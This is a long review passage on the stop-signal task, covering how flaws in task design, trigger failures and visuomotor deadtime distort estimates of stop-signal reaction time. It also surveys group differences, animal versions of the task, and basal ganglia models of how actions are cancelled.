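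They consider the replacement of the arrow by the stop signal the most serious problem. The arrow stayed on the screen for an average of 569 milliseconds on go trials but only 228 on stop trials. People respond more slowly to briefer stimuli, so the go process probably differs between the two kinds of trial. The children's accuracy supports this. They pressed the correct key on 90% of go trials with a response but only 79% of failed stops, and they were less accurate when the stop signal came sooner. In other stop-signal experiments, accuracy is about the same on go trials and failed stops.

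On 9% of stop trials the delay was zero, so the left or right arrow never appeared. The children still pressed a key on about 40% of these trials. A programming error explains a small share of these presses. If a child pressed within 50 milliseconds when the delay was 50 milliseconds, the program recorded the same press on every later stop trial and kept the delay at zero for the rest of the session. This happened to 2.7% of the children. Some other faults are minor. For example, the program never presented two stop trials in a row, but Bissett and colleagues found no sign that the children had learned this.

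*Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* uses simulations to test whether the violations have serious consequences. The simulations cover three ways in which a brief arrow might affect the children. The standard calculation gave a mean SSRT of 282 milliseconds when the simulated data obeyed the race model, 207 when the children processed the arrow more slowly, 343 when they guessed, and 260 when they became confused and both went and stopped more slowly. The error could therefore be large, and its direction depends on how the brief arrow actually affected the children.

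Researchers involved in designing the task replied that the ABCD study is mainly about differences between children, so an error that shifts every child's SSRT by a similar amount would do little harm if it preserved their rank order. Bissett and colleagues tested this with 8,207 simulated children. When true SSRTs varied widely between children, with a standard deviation of 85 milliseconds, the rank order under the three alternatives correlated with the order under the race model at 0.93 on average. With a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, the correlation fell to 0.78. The standard deviation averaged 43 milliseconds in 20 ordinary stop-signal conditions, so a realistic correlation is probably between 0.78 and 0.93.

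The correlation was still 0.54 when all the simulated children had exactly the same true SSRT, so some of the agreement must come from differences in go speed and in delays, which enter every calculation, rather than from differences in stopping. Bissett and colleagues advise against estimating SSRT from the ABCD data unless someone shows that the fault does not distort the conclusions. They say the designers did not deny that the faults exist.

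*A cognitive process modeling framework for the ABCD study stop-signal task* (2023) instead includes the task's main fault in its model. The model assumes that a child gathers evidence for "left" and "right" until one reaches a threshold. At a delay of zero there is no arrow, so the evidence favours neither side. As the delay lengthens, the evidence favours the correct side more strongly, up to the level on go trials. Weng, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based analysis of stop-signal data reveals robust neural and clinical correlates*, applied this model to more than 1,000 young people in IMAGEN, a European study that uses the same task. The model described their responses adequately, and simulations indicated that its parameters could be estimated reliably. A stop-signal study with this design may therefore still be usable, but its SSRTs depend on whether the model correctly describes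 the effect of the brief arrow.

### Stop signals that never start the stop process

A subject whose attention has drifted may miss the stop signal, or notice it and do nothing. Researchers call this a trigger failure. The stop process never starts, and the subject presses as on a go trial. *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures* adds one number to the race model for this, the probability *p* that a stop signal fails to start the stop process:

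P(respond | SSD) = p + (1 − p) × P(the go process finishes first | SSD)

Even at very short delays, where a subject would otherwise almost always stop, trigger failures keep the share of failed stops from falling below *p*, the probability of a trigger failure. They also add to the failed stops some slow presses that a working stop process would have cancelled. Researchers estimate *p* together with the distributions of go times and SSRTs.

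If a researcher ignores trigger failures, the estimated SSRT is too long. Trigger failures make the subject miss more stops, so the staircase shortens the delay until half of the stops succeed again. The integration method then subtracts this shorter delay from the same go time. The table shows how large the error is for the invented subject from the previous section, whose true SSRT is 260 milliseconds, at trigger-failure rates that researchers have estimated for real groups.

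| Group with this rate | Trigger failures | Delay at which the invented subject fails half the stops | SSRT from the integration method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 230 ms | 260 ms |
| Healthy adults (upper estimate) | 10% | 219 ms | 271 ms |
| Children without ADHD | 13% | 215 ms | 275 ms |
| Adults with schizophrenia | 18% | 208 ms | 282 ms |
| Children with ADHD | 31% | 182 ms | 308 ms |

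Two groups with the same stopping speed could thus appear to differ by 33 milliseconds only because one misses more signals. The error is proportional to the spread of a subject's go times.

In *Cognitive Modeling Suggests That Attentional Failures Drive Longer Stop-Signal Reaction Time Estimates*, Weigard, Heathcote and colleagues (2019) analysed data from 209 children with ADHD and 99 without, aged about ten, who had to press a key for X or O and stop when they heard a tone. By the mean method, SSRT was 424 milliseconds in the ADHD group and 317 in the other, a difference of 0.72 standard deviations, which agrees with earlier studies. In a model fitted to the same data, however, the bell-curve part of the SSRT distribution was about the same in both groups. Children with ADHD instead had a longer tail of slow stops and more than twice as many trigger failures. They also failed to respond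 on 5% of go trials, compared with 2% in the other group, which fits with lapses of attention.

To find out which difference mattered more, Weigard and colleagues simulated both groups and measured how far apart they were in the delay at which they stopped half the time. They repeated this with one parameter at a time held equal between the groups, and concluded that trigger failures drove the difference. Each child had only 50 stop trials, so the estimates are for groups and can't show which children have trouble with attention and which with stopping.

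There is little evidence that trigger failures measure impulsivity better than SSRT does. Only 5 of the 209 children had the mainly hyperactive and impulsive form of ADHD. The others had the inattentive or combined form, so the study could not separate impulsivity from inattention. *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway* reports that people with more trigger failures also miss more go signals, which again suggests inattention. If they press because they didn't register the stop signal, the error doesn't show that they struggle to hold back. They also have much longer SSRTs, even though the model estimates SSRT and trigger failures separately.

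Some findings do not fit the trigger-failure model. After a trigger failure the go process runs alone, so responses on failed stop trials should be no slower than go responses, but Bissett and colleagues found slower ones at short stop-signal delays. They suggest that a stop process may be partly triggered, which slows the press without cancelling it. Weng and colleagues found that a model without trigger failures best accounted for the data from their 19- and 23-year-olds. They infer that such lapses matter less at those ages than in the younger ABCD children. Another possible explanation is that their model comparison penalised complexity, and 60 stop trials per person may be too few to justify the extra parameter.

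### Visuomotor deadtime

Even an attentive person with perfect self-control cannot stop instantly. The stop signal takes time to travel from the eye to the parts of the brain that decide on the movement, and a movement that can no longer be cancelled takes more time to reach the key. The sum of these two delays is the visuomotor deadtime. Statham and colleagues argue that it makes up most of the SSRT for key presses, and that it differs enough between people to be mistaken for a difference in inhibition.

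They read it off the response times. If the stop signal comes 100 milliseconds after the arrow, a press 20 milliseconds later can't have anything to do with it. Such presses should be just as common on stop trials as on go trials, and only after the deadtime should some begin to go missing. The method looks for this moment:

1. Measure every failed stop from the appearance of the stop signal instead of the arrow, and pool all delays.
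2. Treat the go times in the same way, as if a stop signal had appeared, and adjust for the larger number of go trials.
3. Count the presses in bins of 10 milliseconds, smooth the counts, and calculate what share of the expected presses is missing at each moment.
4. Find the moment when the missing share is highest, then move back in time until it drops below 2%. The time from the stop signal to this point is the deadtime.

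Statham and colleagues first applied this to seven existing datasets, then preregistered a new study with 37 people. A dot appeared to the left or right, and the participant pressed the button on that side or, in other blocks, looked at the dot. On half of the trials, a second dot appeared on the opposite side 80 to 160 milliseconds later. Participants were told to ignore the second dot if it was the same colour as the first, and to stop if it was the other colour. Each person completed 1,000 go trials, 500 ignore trials and 500 stop trials with the hands, and the same number of each with the eyes.

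For button presses, deadtime averaged 192 milliseconds and SSRT 266. Differences in deadtime accounted for 40% of the variation in SSRT between people. Eye movements use a much simpler motor system, and their deadtime was only 60 milliseconds of an SSRT of 174 and accounted for 7% of the variation. Button presses began to become less frequent at nearly the same moment whether participants had to stop or to ignore the second dot, with an average difference of under 6 milliseconds. The first effect of a stop signal therefore seems to be automatic, with instructions making a difference only later.

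In one experiment, SSRT was 29 milliseconds longer for dim stop signals than for bright ones, although the dim signals were clearly visible and go times did not change. After Statham and colleagues subtracted each person's deadtime, 11 milliseconds of the difference remained. Without that correction, a researcher comparing two groups, one with poorer eyesight, could have reported the whole 29 milliseconds as a difference in inhibition.

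### What the reviewers objected to

*eLife* published the study, unrevised, with three reviews in September 2026. Its editors called the evidence convincing, but one reviewer thought the paper unlikely to change anyone's mind. Logan and Cowan had already written in 1984 that SSRT includes the time to register the stop signal and the part of the movement that nobody can cancel. Statham and colleagues agree, but reply that later researchers have treated differences in SSRT as differences in control, and that nobody had measured on this scale how much of those differences comes from deadtime.

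Another reviewer objected to the paper's figures for the variance that SSRT and deadtime share, which are 85% in the old datasets and 80% in the new one. These figures combine hand and eye movements. Both measures are much longer for hands, so they would correlate strongly even if they were unrelated among people using the same kind of movement. Statham and colleagues replied that the correlation in the old datasets is 0.43 once they remove differences between conditions, which means the measures share about 18% of their variance. That 18% and the 40% for button presses in the new study are better guides to differences between people.

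The reviewer also pointed out that some correlation between deadtime and SSRT is inevitable, because deadtime is part of SSRT. A past finding needs revision only if deadtime, and not the rest of SSRT, produced it. The rest is affected by trigger failures and estimation errors, as any SSRT is, so it isn't a pure measure of inhibition either.

The new study also used only delays at which Bissett and colleagues found slow failed stops. Its task was selective, and they found the problem to be worse in selective tasks. Its SSRTs are therefore open to doubt. One reviewer noted that many participants' success rates changed by only 20 to 30 percentage points across the delays, and that some never crossed 50%. Statham and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of delays, and report that the correlation for button presses was about the same, at 0.64, among participants whose rates did cross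 50%. Slow failed stops are less of a problem for the deadtime estimates, because that method does not assume that the go process continues undisturbed after the signal takes effect.

### The selective stopping delay

SSRT depends on how often a person tries to stop as well as how fast they stop, so subtracting deadtime from it does not give the speed of stopping. Statham and colleagues therefore propose a new measure, the selective stopping delay. After either kind of second dot, a stop signal or a dot to be ignored, participants at first make fewer presses. Many of the missing presses come a little later if the dot was to be ignored, as if the participant had paused and then continued, but many never come if it was a stop signal. The selective stopping delay is the time from the start of this drop in presses to the moment when the two kinds of trial begin to differ. It is meant to measure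 the shortest time in which a person can use the signal's meaning to decide to stop.

The selective stopping delay was positive for everyone with eye movements and for most participants with button presses. It did not correlate significantly with SSRT or with how often people stopped. Statham and colleagues take this as a sign that the delay avoids the faults of SSRT. A reviewer replied that a very noisy measure would not correlate with anything either. Seven participants had slightly negative delays for button presses, which should be impossible, and the researchers had moved some of the starting points by hand after looking at the curves. They accept these points and plan to report how consistent the measure is across different halves of the data. Until then, the measure is promising, but there is little evidence that it is reliable. It also includes the time needed to tell the two colours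 apart, which an ordinary stop-signal task does not require.

### Retests and other tests of control

If SSRT measures a lasting trait, people should keep roughly the same rank when they repeat the test. In the IMAGEN study, Weng and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between SSRTs at ages 19 and 23. The correlation was 0.39 when they used the model that corrects for the brief arrow, which is not significantly different, so this fault in the task design is probably not the main reason for the instability.

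People may change in four years, but measurement error alone could produce a figure this low. In the large simulation for the consensus guide, estimated SSRTs correlated with the true ones at 0.57. Two independent measurements of that quality would correlate at only about 0.32 (0.57 squared), even if nobody changed. The comparison is rough because that simulation included shorter sessions than IMAGEN's. Weng and colleagues also attribute the low figure to the small number of stop trials, 60 compared with 300 go trials. The most stable measure in their study was how efficiently a person gathers evidence about which way the arrow points, which is part of going rather than stopping.

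Correlations with other tests give little support for treating SSRT as a measure of general self-control. Statham and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study by Hedge and colleagues. SSRT shared 27% of its variance with the number of wrong presses in the go/no-go task. It shared less than 2% with scores from the flanker task, in which people respond to a central arrow and ignore its neighbours, and the Stroop task, in which they name the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour. Deadtime predicted SSRT better than any of these, accounting for 40% of its variance. Noise in the other tests would also lower their correlations with SSRT, so the figures do not show that the abilities are unrelated.

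### Which group differences hold up

Longer SSRTs in ADHD are among the most consistent results in this field. Statham and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Lipszyc and Schachar, in which all but one of 68 studies found longer SSRTs in people with ADHD, and one from 2023 by Senkowski and colleagues that added 19 papers, again with a single exception. The difference is certainly real as a difference in SSRT. The dispute is over what causes it, and the same is true of other groups:

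| Group with longer SSRT | Slow responses at short delays | Trigger failures | Deadtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with ADHD | Probably a small influence in the sample of Weigard and colleagues, where delays averaged about 400 ms | Explain much of the difference; a longer tail of slow stops remains | Untested |
| Adults with ADHD | Open | Open | Untested |
| Adults with schizophrenia | Open | Frequent, at up to 18% of stop trials | Untested |
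| People with Parkinson's disease | Open | Open | Untested |
| Healthy people after drinking alcohol | Open | Open | Rose along with SSRT in one reanalysis |

None of these differences has yet passed all three tests for a difference in stopping speed. For children with ADHD, other evidence also points away from a specific problem with inhibition. *The Impact of Financial Reward Contingencies on Cognitive Function Profiles* summarises meta-analyses in which these children had longer SSRTs but also slower go responses, and their SSRTs were not unusually long relative to their go times. Slow movements or poor attention could produce this pattern. In adults with ADHD, SSRT was longer although average go times were normal. Slow movements are unlikely to explain this, because they would also delay go responses. But the adults' go times were more variable, and both trigger failures and the mean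 method's errors can inflate SSRT in people with variable go times.

Genetic evidence is consistent with these findings. *Shared genetic etiology between ADHD, task-related behavioral measures and brain activation* used a score that adds up many genetic variants, each of which slightly raises the risk of ADHD. Among 454 young people, higher scores were associated with slower and more variable go responses, and the score explained 1.4% of the variation in each. The score was not significantly related to SSRT, but SSRT is a noisy measure, so an association that small could have gone undetected.

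Problems with attention are also an alternative explanation for why patients with schizophrenia have difficulty stopping. *Failures of cognitive control or attention?* applied the trigger-failure model to data from two earlier studies to find out how much of this difficulty came from failing to take in the signal. The high rate of trigger failures suggests that at least part of it did.

Weng and colleagues found little sign that poor inhibition goes with drug use, a link many researchers also expect. Young people who smoked more cigarettes and cannabis tended to gather evidence less efficiently, decide less cautiously and miss more go signals. These measures predicted smoking only weakly, and the speed and variability of stopping added little or nothing to the prediction. No part of the model predicted the use of alcohol or other drugs. With more than 1,000 participants, the study would probably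 have detected a strong link between SSRT and smoking, but the low reliability of SSRT could have hidden a weak one.

Researchers first checked deadtime in the case of alcohol. A 2023 meta-analysis of 26 studies by McPhee and Hendershot concluded that drinking lengthens SSRT and therefore weakens inhibitory control. Statham and colleagues reanalysed one of those studies and found that alcohol lengthened the deadtime for button presses by 25 milliseconds on stop trials and 52 on ignore trials. Both deadtime and SSRT changed much less for eye movements. Statham and colleagues suggest that slower signals and movements could explain the whole effect. They did not report SSRT with deadtime subtracted, but have promised to do so after a reviewer asked.

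Researchers could run similar checks for ADHD, schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease, mostly with data they already have. A deadtime estimate needs about 250 stop trials, far more than most patients complete, and using too few trials overestimates the deadtime. But researchers can pool trials from several people to compare groups. Parkinson's disease is an obvious place to start because it slows movement, regardless of its effect on the ability to stop.

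## Animal experiments and recordings of the brain

Much of the evidence on how the brain cancels an action comes from monkeys and rats, because researchers can record from single nerve cells in animals but rarely in people. The stop-signal task suits animals better than many other tests of control. *Reactive and Proactive Adaptation of Cognitive and Motor Neural Signals* contrasts it with the Stroop task, which relies on a reading habit that monkeys and rats lack. But experimenters can't tell an animal to respond quickly and not to wait for the stop signal, so it has to learn both rules from rewards, which usually takes weeks.

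### Teaching the task with rewards

Most monkey experiments use eye movements. In the task that *Neuronal activity in posterior parietal cortex area LIP* describes, the monkey looks at a spot in the centre of a screen. The spot disappears just as a target appears to one side, and the monkey has 500 milliseconds to make a saccade, a quick jump of the eyes, to the target. On 33% of trials the central spot comes back after the stop-signal delay (SSD), and the monkey must keep looking at the centre. The monkey gets a drop of liquid for each correct trial. The time limit replaces the instruction not to wait, since a monkey that hesitates too long loses the reward.

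Experimenters adjust the stop-signal delay for monkeys much as they do for people. In *Functional architecture of executive control and associated event-related potentials in macaques*, a staircase kept the failure rate near 50%, with delays about 50 milliseconds apart for one monkey and about 100 milliseconds apart for the other. Stop signals are often more common than in human experiments, which could encourage monkeys to slow down. In *Laminar architecture of visual and auditory responses in the supplementary eye field*, they appeared on about 40% of trials.

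Rats usually do the task with two levers, working for food. As *Behavioral models of impulsivity in relation to ADHD* describes, the rat learns to press one lever and then the other as fast as it can. On 20% of trials a tone sounds after the first press, and the rat must not press the second lever. Esteves, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents*, consider this very similar to the human task, except that rats need long training. The rat version may be a better test of cancellation in one respect, because the rat is already on its way to the second lever when the tone sounds, whereas muscle recordings show that people have begun to move their finger in only about half of their successful stops.

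Schmidt and Berke (2017), in *A Pause-then-Cancel model of stopping*, describe a version of the stop-signal task for recording from the brains of rats. The rat puts its nose into a central hole and waits for a tone, whose pitch indicates whether to move to the left or right hole. On 30% of trials a burst of noise follows, and the rat must keep its nose in place for another 500 to 900 milliseconds to earn a sugar pellet. The researchers kept the delay between tone and noise constant throughout each session so that they could line up the recordings from many trials. A fixed delay can encourage rats to wait for the noise, but the researchers found no sign of this. The rats' failed stops resembled the faster part of their go responses, as the race model predicts.

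### Mice that train themselves

Mice are useful for studying genes, but few laboratories had taught them the task. Training took about 44 days, and the stop signal was a 100-decibel noise that required a soundproof box. Caglayan, Stumpenhorst and Winter (2021), in *The Stop Signal Task for Measuring Behavioral Inhibition in Mice*, automated the procedure. Their mice lived in groups in a cage connected to a test chamber by a tunnel with two doors. Each mouse carried an identity chip and could choose when to come for a 30-minute session, and the doors let through one animal at a time.

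The mice learned in three stages:

1. Poke the nose into a lit hole to get a food pellet.
2. Poke a first hole to start the trial, then a second one within a time limit, which became shorter as the mouse improved.
3. Leave the second hole alone if a 70-decibel buzzer sounds. At this stage the buzzer sounded on 20% of trials, at the moment of the first poke.

A mouse that poked the second hole despite the buzzer received a mild puff of air and a 45-second timeout. With the air puff, the mice held back on a median of 94% of trials with the buzzer, compared with 84% in an earlier study that used only a timeout. The two studies took place in different laboratories, but a pilot experiment also suggests that the puff helped. Six mice trained for 28 days without the puff held back inconsistently, and improved once the researchers introduced it.

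The 94% measures action restraint because the buzzer sounded at the very start. It is also relevant to cancellation, since a mouse that ignores the buzzer when stopping is easy will presumably ignore it when stopping is hard, and these lapses act like trigger failures.

For the test, ten mice spent ten days on trials where the buzzer sounded 75, 150 or 300 milliseconds before the mouse's average response time. They stopped less often when the buzzer sounded closer to that time, and their inhibition functions fitted the race model reasonably well. The median stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) was 88 milliseconds, compared with about 350 in the earlier study.

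Caglayan and colleagues attribute the shorter SSRT partly to the better baseline, but the baseline can explain only a little of the 262-millisecond difference. Suppose a mouse's go times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, about what they measured. The standard calculation would overestimate its SSRT by about 48 milliseconds if it ignored 16% of the signals, and by about 16 if it ignored 6%. The better baseline would then account for only about 32 milliseconds of the difference. Their other explanation is more convincing. Their mice were not on restricted food, moved slowly and had to push their whole head into the second hole, so they could probably still cancel the movement very late.

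### Why SSRTs differ so much between species

*How Do Common Marmosets Maintain the Balance* (Samandra, Rosa and Mansouri, 2025) reports the first SSRTs for marmosets, which are small monkeys. Four animals learned to touch a shape on a screen for fruit juice. The shape filled the screen at first, sometimes with mashed banana smeared on it, and gradually shrank during training. In the final task, a marmoset touched one shape to start the trial, let go, and then had to touch a second shape unless a blue cross appeared. The cross appeared on about 30% of trials, and a staircase adjusted its delay in steps of 100 milliseconds.

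The marmosets' average SSRTs ranged from 677 to 1,465 milliseconds. The table compares them with figures that Samandra et al. and Caglayan et al. collected from other studies.

| Animal and response | Typical go time | SSRT |
|---|---|---|
| Human, releasing a switch | 450 ms | 200 ms |
| Macaque, releasing a switch | 800 ms | 250 ms |
| Macaque, eye movement | not given | 60–140 ms |
| Mouse, second nose poke (Caglayan and colleagues) | 921 ms | 88 ms |
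| Mouse, second nose poke (earlier study) | 656 ms | 350 ms |
| Marmoset, touching a screen | 1,076–2,386 ms | 677–1,465 ms |

The differences in SSRT between species do not show that mice have more self-control than people, or that marmosets have almost none. Samandra and colleagues attribute the marmosets' long SSRTs mainly to their slow responses, because the animals had to move their whole body to reach the screen. In the race model, however, slow responses alone do not lengthen SSRT, because the staircase would lengthen the stop-signal delay by the same amount. More likely, a marmoset that has lunged at the screen can't stop itself in the last part of the movement, and the time this part takes is included in the SSRT.

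The estimates are also rough. Samandra and colleagues used the mean method, which overestimates SSRT when subjects stop on more than half of stop trials. All four marmosets did, and the one with the longest SSRT stopped most often, on 65% of stop trials. They included any session in which the animal started at least 25 trials, so a session could have as few as eight stop trials.

SSRT also depends on how easy the stop signal is to see. *Visual salience of the stop signal* tested this in monkeys reaching for targets on a touchscreen. One monkey's SSRT was 186 milliseconds when the signal was easy to see, 235 when it was harder and 350 when it was hardest. Comparing SSRTs between species is therefore meaningful only if the signals are equally noticeable and the movements equally easy to stop.

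### Which neurons change in time

Animal researchers also use SSRT to rule out neurons that respond too late to help cancel a movement. If a monkey needs 100 milliseconds to cancel a saccade, a neuron whose activity first changes 130 milliseconds after the stop signal cannot have helped to cancel it. The change must be a consequence of stopping or reflect something else, such as the expected reward.

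To apply this test, researchers need to know what the neuron would have done without a stop signal. They can't simply compare successful stops with all go trials. Successful stops happen mostly when the go process is slow, so the neuron would probably be less active on those trials anyway. The usual procedure, which Schmidt and Berke call latency-matching, avoids this:

1. Calculate SSRT from the animal's behaviour.
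2. Select the go trials on which the response came later than SSD + SSRT. These are the responses that a stop signal would have cancelled.
3. Compare the neuron's activity on these slow go trials with its activity on successful stops.
4. Find the moment when the two begin to differ, and check whether it comes before SSD + SSRT.

In 1998, Hanes, Schall and colleagues recorded from neurons in the frontal eye field, an area of the frontal cortex that directs the gaze. Some neurons there, called movement neurons, fire faster and faster before a saccade, which begins when their activity reaches a threshold. On successful stops, this activity started to grow as usual but then fell before the SSRT had passed. Fixation neurons, which fire while the eyes keep still and stop firing before a saccade, became active again within the same time. Neurons that responded only to the sight of the target showed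 no such change in that time. In *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements*, Schall reports the same result for movement and fixation neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that also controls eye movements.

The test can therefore distinguish neurons that control a movement from neurons that are only active around the same time. *Neuronal activity in posterior parietal cortex area LIP* used the stop-signal task to study an area further back in the brain, where neurons also fire before saccades, and concluded that their activity is not sufficient to produce a saccade.

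Passing the test doesn't prove that a neuron causes stopping, since its activity might only reflect that of other neurons that do. The test also relies on the SSRT to set the deadline. If lapses of attention or the last, unstoppable part of a movement inflate the SSRT, some neurons whose activity changed too late will seem to have changed in time.

### How interacting neurons can look independent

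The recordings appeared to contradict the race model's assumption that the go and stop processes are independent. Movement and fixation neurons inhibit each other, yet the monkeys' behaviour looked as if the two processes were independent.

Boucher and colleagues resolved this in 2007 with the interactive race model. It has a GO unit and a STOP unit, each with a level of activity that grows over time with some random variation. In simplified form, the activity changes at each moment by

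change in GO = a − β × STOP + noise

change in STOP = b − β′ × GO + noise

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which the units grow when undisturbed, and β and β′ are how strongly each inhibits the other. A saccade begins when GO reaches a threshold. STOP stays at zero for some time after the stop signal, because the signal first has to travel from the eye. Schall reports that the model matched both the monkeys' behaviour and the activity of their neurons only if STOP inhibited GO late and strongly.

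A simple case without noise shows why. Suppose the STOP unit becomes active 180 milliseconds after the target appears. A saccade due at 160 milliseconds has already begun, so its timing is the same as on a go trial. If the inhibition is strong enough to reverse the growth of GO at once, saccades due at 200 or 240 milliseconds never happen. An independent race whose stop process finished at 180 milliseconds would produce the same result. If the inhibition only halved the growth rate of GO, those two saccades would still happen, at 220 and 300 milliseconds, and failed stops would be slower than the race model allows.

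The two units are therefore independent for most of the SSRT, because only one of them is active, and they interact briefly at the end. This agrees with the later finding that visuomotor deadtime makes up most of the SSRT for key presses.

The model could also explain why failed stops can be slow at short delays. If the stop process varies in strength, as Bissett and colleagues suggested, β would sometimes be too small to reverse the growth of GO.

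It is less certain that the model applies to hand movements. *Competing basal ganglia pathways* compared it with a model in which the stop process starts from the current state of the go process, so a movement close to its threshold is harder to stop. The second model fitted people's manual responses better. Eye and hand movements may therefore depend on somewhat different mechanisms, and the strongest evidence from single neurons concerns eye movements.

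### The proposed circuit in people

Researchers have inferred a human stopping circuit from brain scans, electrical recordings and anatomy. *Neuroanatomical Changes in the Stopping Network Across the Adult Lifespan* describes its core as the inferior frontal gyrus (a fold at the side of the frontal lobe), the pre-supplementary motor area (near the midline) and the subthalamic nucleus (a small cluster of cells deep in the brain). Most accounts attribute the frontal lobe's role in stopping to the right inferior frontal gyrus.

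The subthalamic nucleus belongs to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to start and suppress movements. Their output cells constantly inhibit the areas that produce movement. In rats, the output structure that matters most here is the substantia nigra pars reticulata. Diesburg and Wessel (2021), in *The Pause-then-Cancel model of human action-stopping*, describe three pathways that change this output:

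| Pathway | Route | Effect on movement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Cortex to striatum to output cells | Reduces the inhibition, so the movement can start |
| Hyperdirect | Cortex straight to subthalamic nucleus, then output cells | Quickly increases the inhibition |
| Indirect | Cortex to striatum to globus pallidus, then subthalamic nucleus and output cells | Increases the inhibition more slowly |

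In the traditional account of human stopping, the frontal areas detect the stop signal and activate the subthalamic nucleus through the hyperdirect pathway, which halts the movement. Brain scans are consistent with this. *A supramodal role of the basal ganglia in memory and motor inhibition* pooled 39 stop-signal studies and found activity in the subthalamic nucleus on both sides of the brain. It cautions that the active regions were so small that the activity could belong to neighbouring structures. Scans also cannot show whether an area became active in time to stop the movement, because they measure blood flow, which changes over seconds.

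Electrical recordings are fast enough to show when the brain responds to a stop signal. In *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*, activity over the right frontal cortex increased about 120 milliseconds after the stop signal on successful stops, and the motor areas were suppressed by about 140 milliseconds. Muscle activity began to fall about 60 milliseconds before the end of the SSRT, probably because the end of a key press can't be cancelled. In people, the deadline for a brain signal that helps to stop a key press is therefore nearer 140 milliseconds than the usual SSRT of 200 or more.

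*Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* describes an experiment by Eagle and colleagues on rats with damage to the subthalamic nucleus. These rats more often failed to stop, at every delay, and responded faster on go trials, but their SSRT did not change. The nucleus may therefore be more important for starting the stop process, or for holding back responses in general, than for the speed of stopping.

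### Pause, then cancel

Schmidt and Berke recorded neural activity in several parts of the basal ganglia in rats and found a sequence of changes that a single stop process could not easily explain.

| Structure | Change after the stop signal | When it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Subthalamic nucleus | Activity peaked at about 15 ms | On successful and failed stops, and after go signals too |
| Substantia nigra pars reticulata | Activity peaked at about 35 ms | On successful stops only |
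| Globus pallidus | Activity rose at about 60–80 ms | After stop signals, not go signals |
| Striatum | Movement-related activity collapsed at about 150 ms | On successful stops |

The second row looks like a literal race between two signals to the substantia nigra, excitation from the subthalamic nucleus and inhibition from the striatum. If the inhibition has already begun, the excitation comes too late to have any effect, and the rat moves.

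The response of the subthalamic nucleus is unlikely to be the whole stop process. It also occurs after the go signal, which should not trigger stopping. In many of the neurons it consists of a single impulse, too brief to hold off the inhibition from the striatum. It is too fast for the frontal cortex to have analysed the signal, since even the part of the cortex that first receives sound takes about 12 milliseconds to respond. Schmidt and Berke suggest that the response comes from a structure in the brainstem, where they have recorded responses within about 9 milliseconds.

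They therefore divide stopping into two stages. A fast pause briefly holds up any movement that has not gone too far, and a slower cancel process then shuts down the movement at its source in the striatum. They cite experiments in which a signal to continue sometimes replaced the stop signal. Subjects still responded, but later, as if they had paused without cancelling.

*Arkypallidal Cells Send a Stop Signal to Striatum* identifies cells in the globus pallidus that connect back to the striatum and could carry out the second stage. In rats, these cells responded to stop signals earlier and more strongly than the other main type of cell in the globus pallidus, and their response coincided with the collapse of movement-related activity in the striatum.

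If this account is right, the deadline for neurons is too strict. Suppose the pause delays movements by 40 milliseconds, and the cancel process takes effect 150 milliseconds after the stop signal. A movement due 120 milliseconds after the signal would be delayed until 160, so the cancel process could still stop it. The rat would stop every movement due later than 110 milliseconds, and a researcher would calculate an SSRT of 110. The usual test would then wrongly rule out the cancel process, because it takes effect 40 milliseconds after the SSRT.

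In the same example, a movement due at 90 milliseconds would still happen, but at 130 milliseconds. Failed stops would then include responses that the stop signal had slowed, which violates the assumption of context independence used to estimate the SSRT. Diesburg and Wessel acknowledge that the pause departs from the original race model.

Schmidt and Berke also found that stop signals had no effect if they arrived during a burst of rhythmic activity (about 20 cycles per second) that followed the go signal. They tentatively suggest that this rhythm briefly makes the basal ganglia less responsive to new signals. Vince had proposed a similar unreceptive period in 1948. The rhythm might also contribute to the problems at short delays, though nobody has shown that it does.

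### Whether people need the second stage

Diesburg and Wessel apply the two stages to people. In their version, any striking event sets off the pause through the hyperdirect pathway, whether or not it calls for stopping. The cancel process follows through the indirect pathway and is specific to the action. *Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping* describes how the inferior frontal gyrus would start the pause and the pre-supplementary motor area would start the cancel process.

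This would explain why candidate signs of stopping in human recordings appear at such different times. *Common and unique neurophysiological signatures for the stopping and revising of actions* attributes the earliest signs, at about 150 milliseconds, to the pause. They include the fall in muscle activity and a general drop in the excitability of the motor system, which researchers measure by applying a magnetic pulse to the brain and recording how strongly a muscle twitches. After a stop signal, even muscles not used in the task twitch less.

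Evidence for the second stage is weaker. Tatz, Carlson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping*, note that researchers had found little or no sign of a cancel process in the motor system. *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* argues that no such process is necessary. It used muscle recordings and magnetic pulses in two tasks and found that the general suppression had ended the command to the responding muscle before the SSRT had passed, which would leave nothing for a later signal to cancel.

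Weber and colleagues describe a revised version of the theory, pause-then-retune, in which the second stage either cancels the action or changes it. The revision is meant to cover tasks in which people press with both hands and must stop only one. The hand that continues is usually late, as if both had stopped and one had started again. But if the pause alone can stop both hands, the second stage explains how the remaining response starts, not how the other one stopped. This is a serious objection to the human version of the theory, but it has less force against the rat version, because direct recordings in rats show a later signal specific to stopping.

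### Stopping or noticing something rare

Stop signals are rare, so activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus after one could reflect either stopping the movement or paying attention to an unusual event. Hampshire and colleagues reported in 2010 that this area responds to important signals whether or not they require the subject to stop, which favours the attention explanation.

Comparing successful with failed stops controls for the rarity of the stop signal, because the signal appears in both. But people may succeed on the trials where they notice the signal sooner, so stronger frontal activity on successful stops could still reflect attention.

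Diesburg and Wessel argue that this is a false choice. If every striking event automatically suppresses movement, attention to the stop signal and the first stage of stopping always occur together, and no experiment can fully separate them. This fits Statham and colleagues' finding that button presses become less frequent almost equally soon after a signal to stop and a signal to ignore. The frontal cortex may not produce this early suppression, since the rats' fastest response to the stop signal came too soon to have started there.

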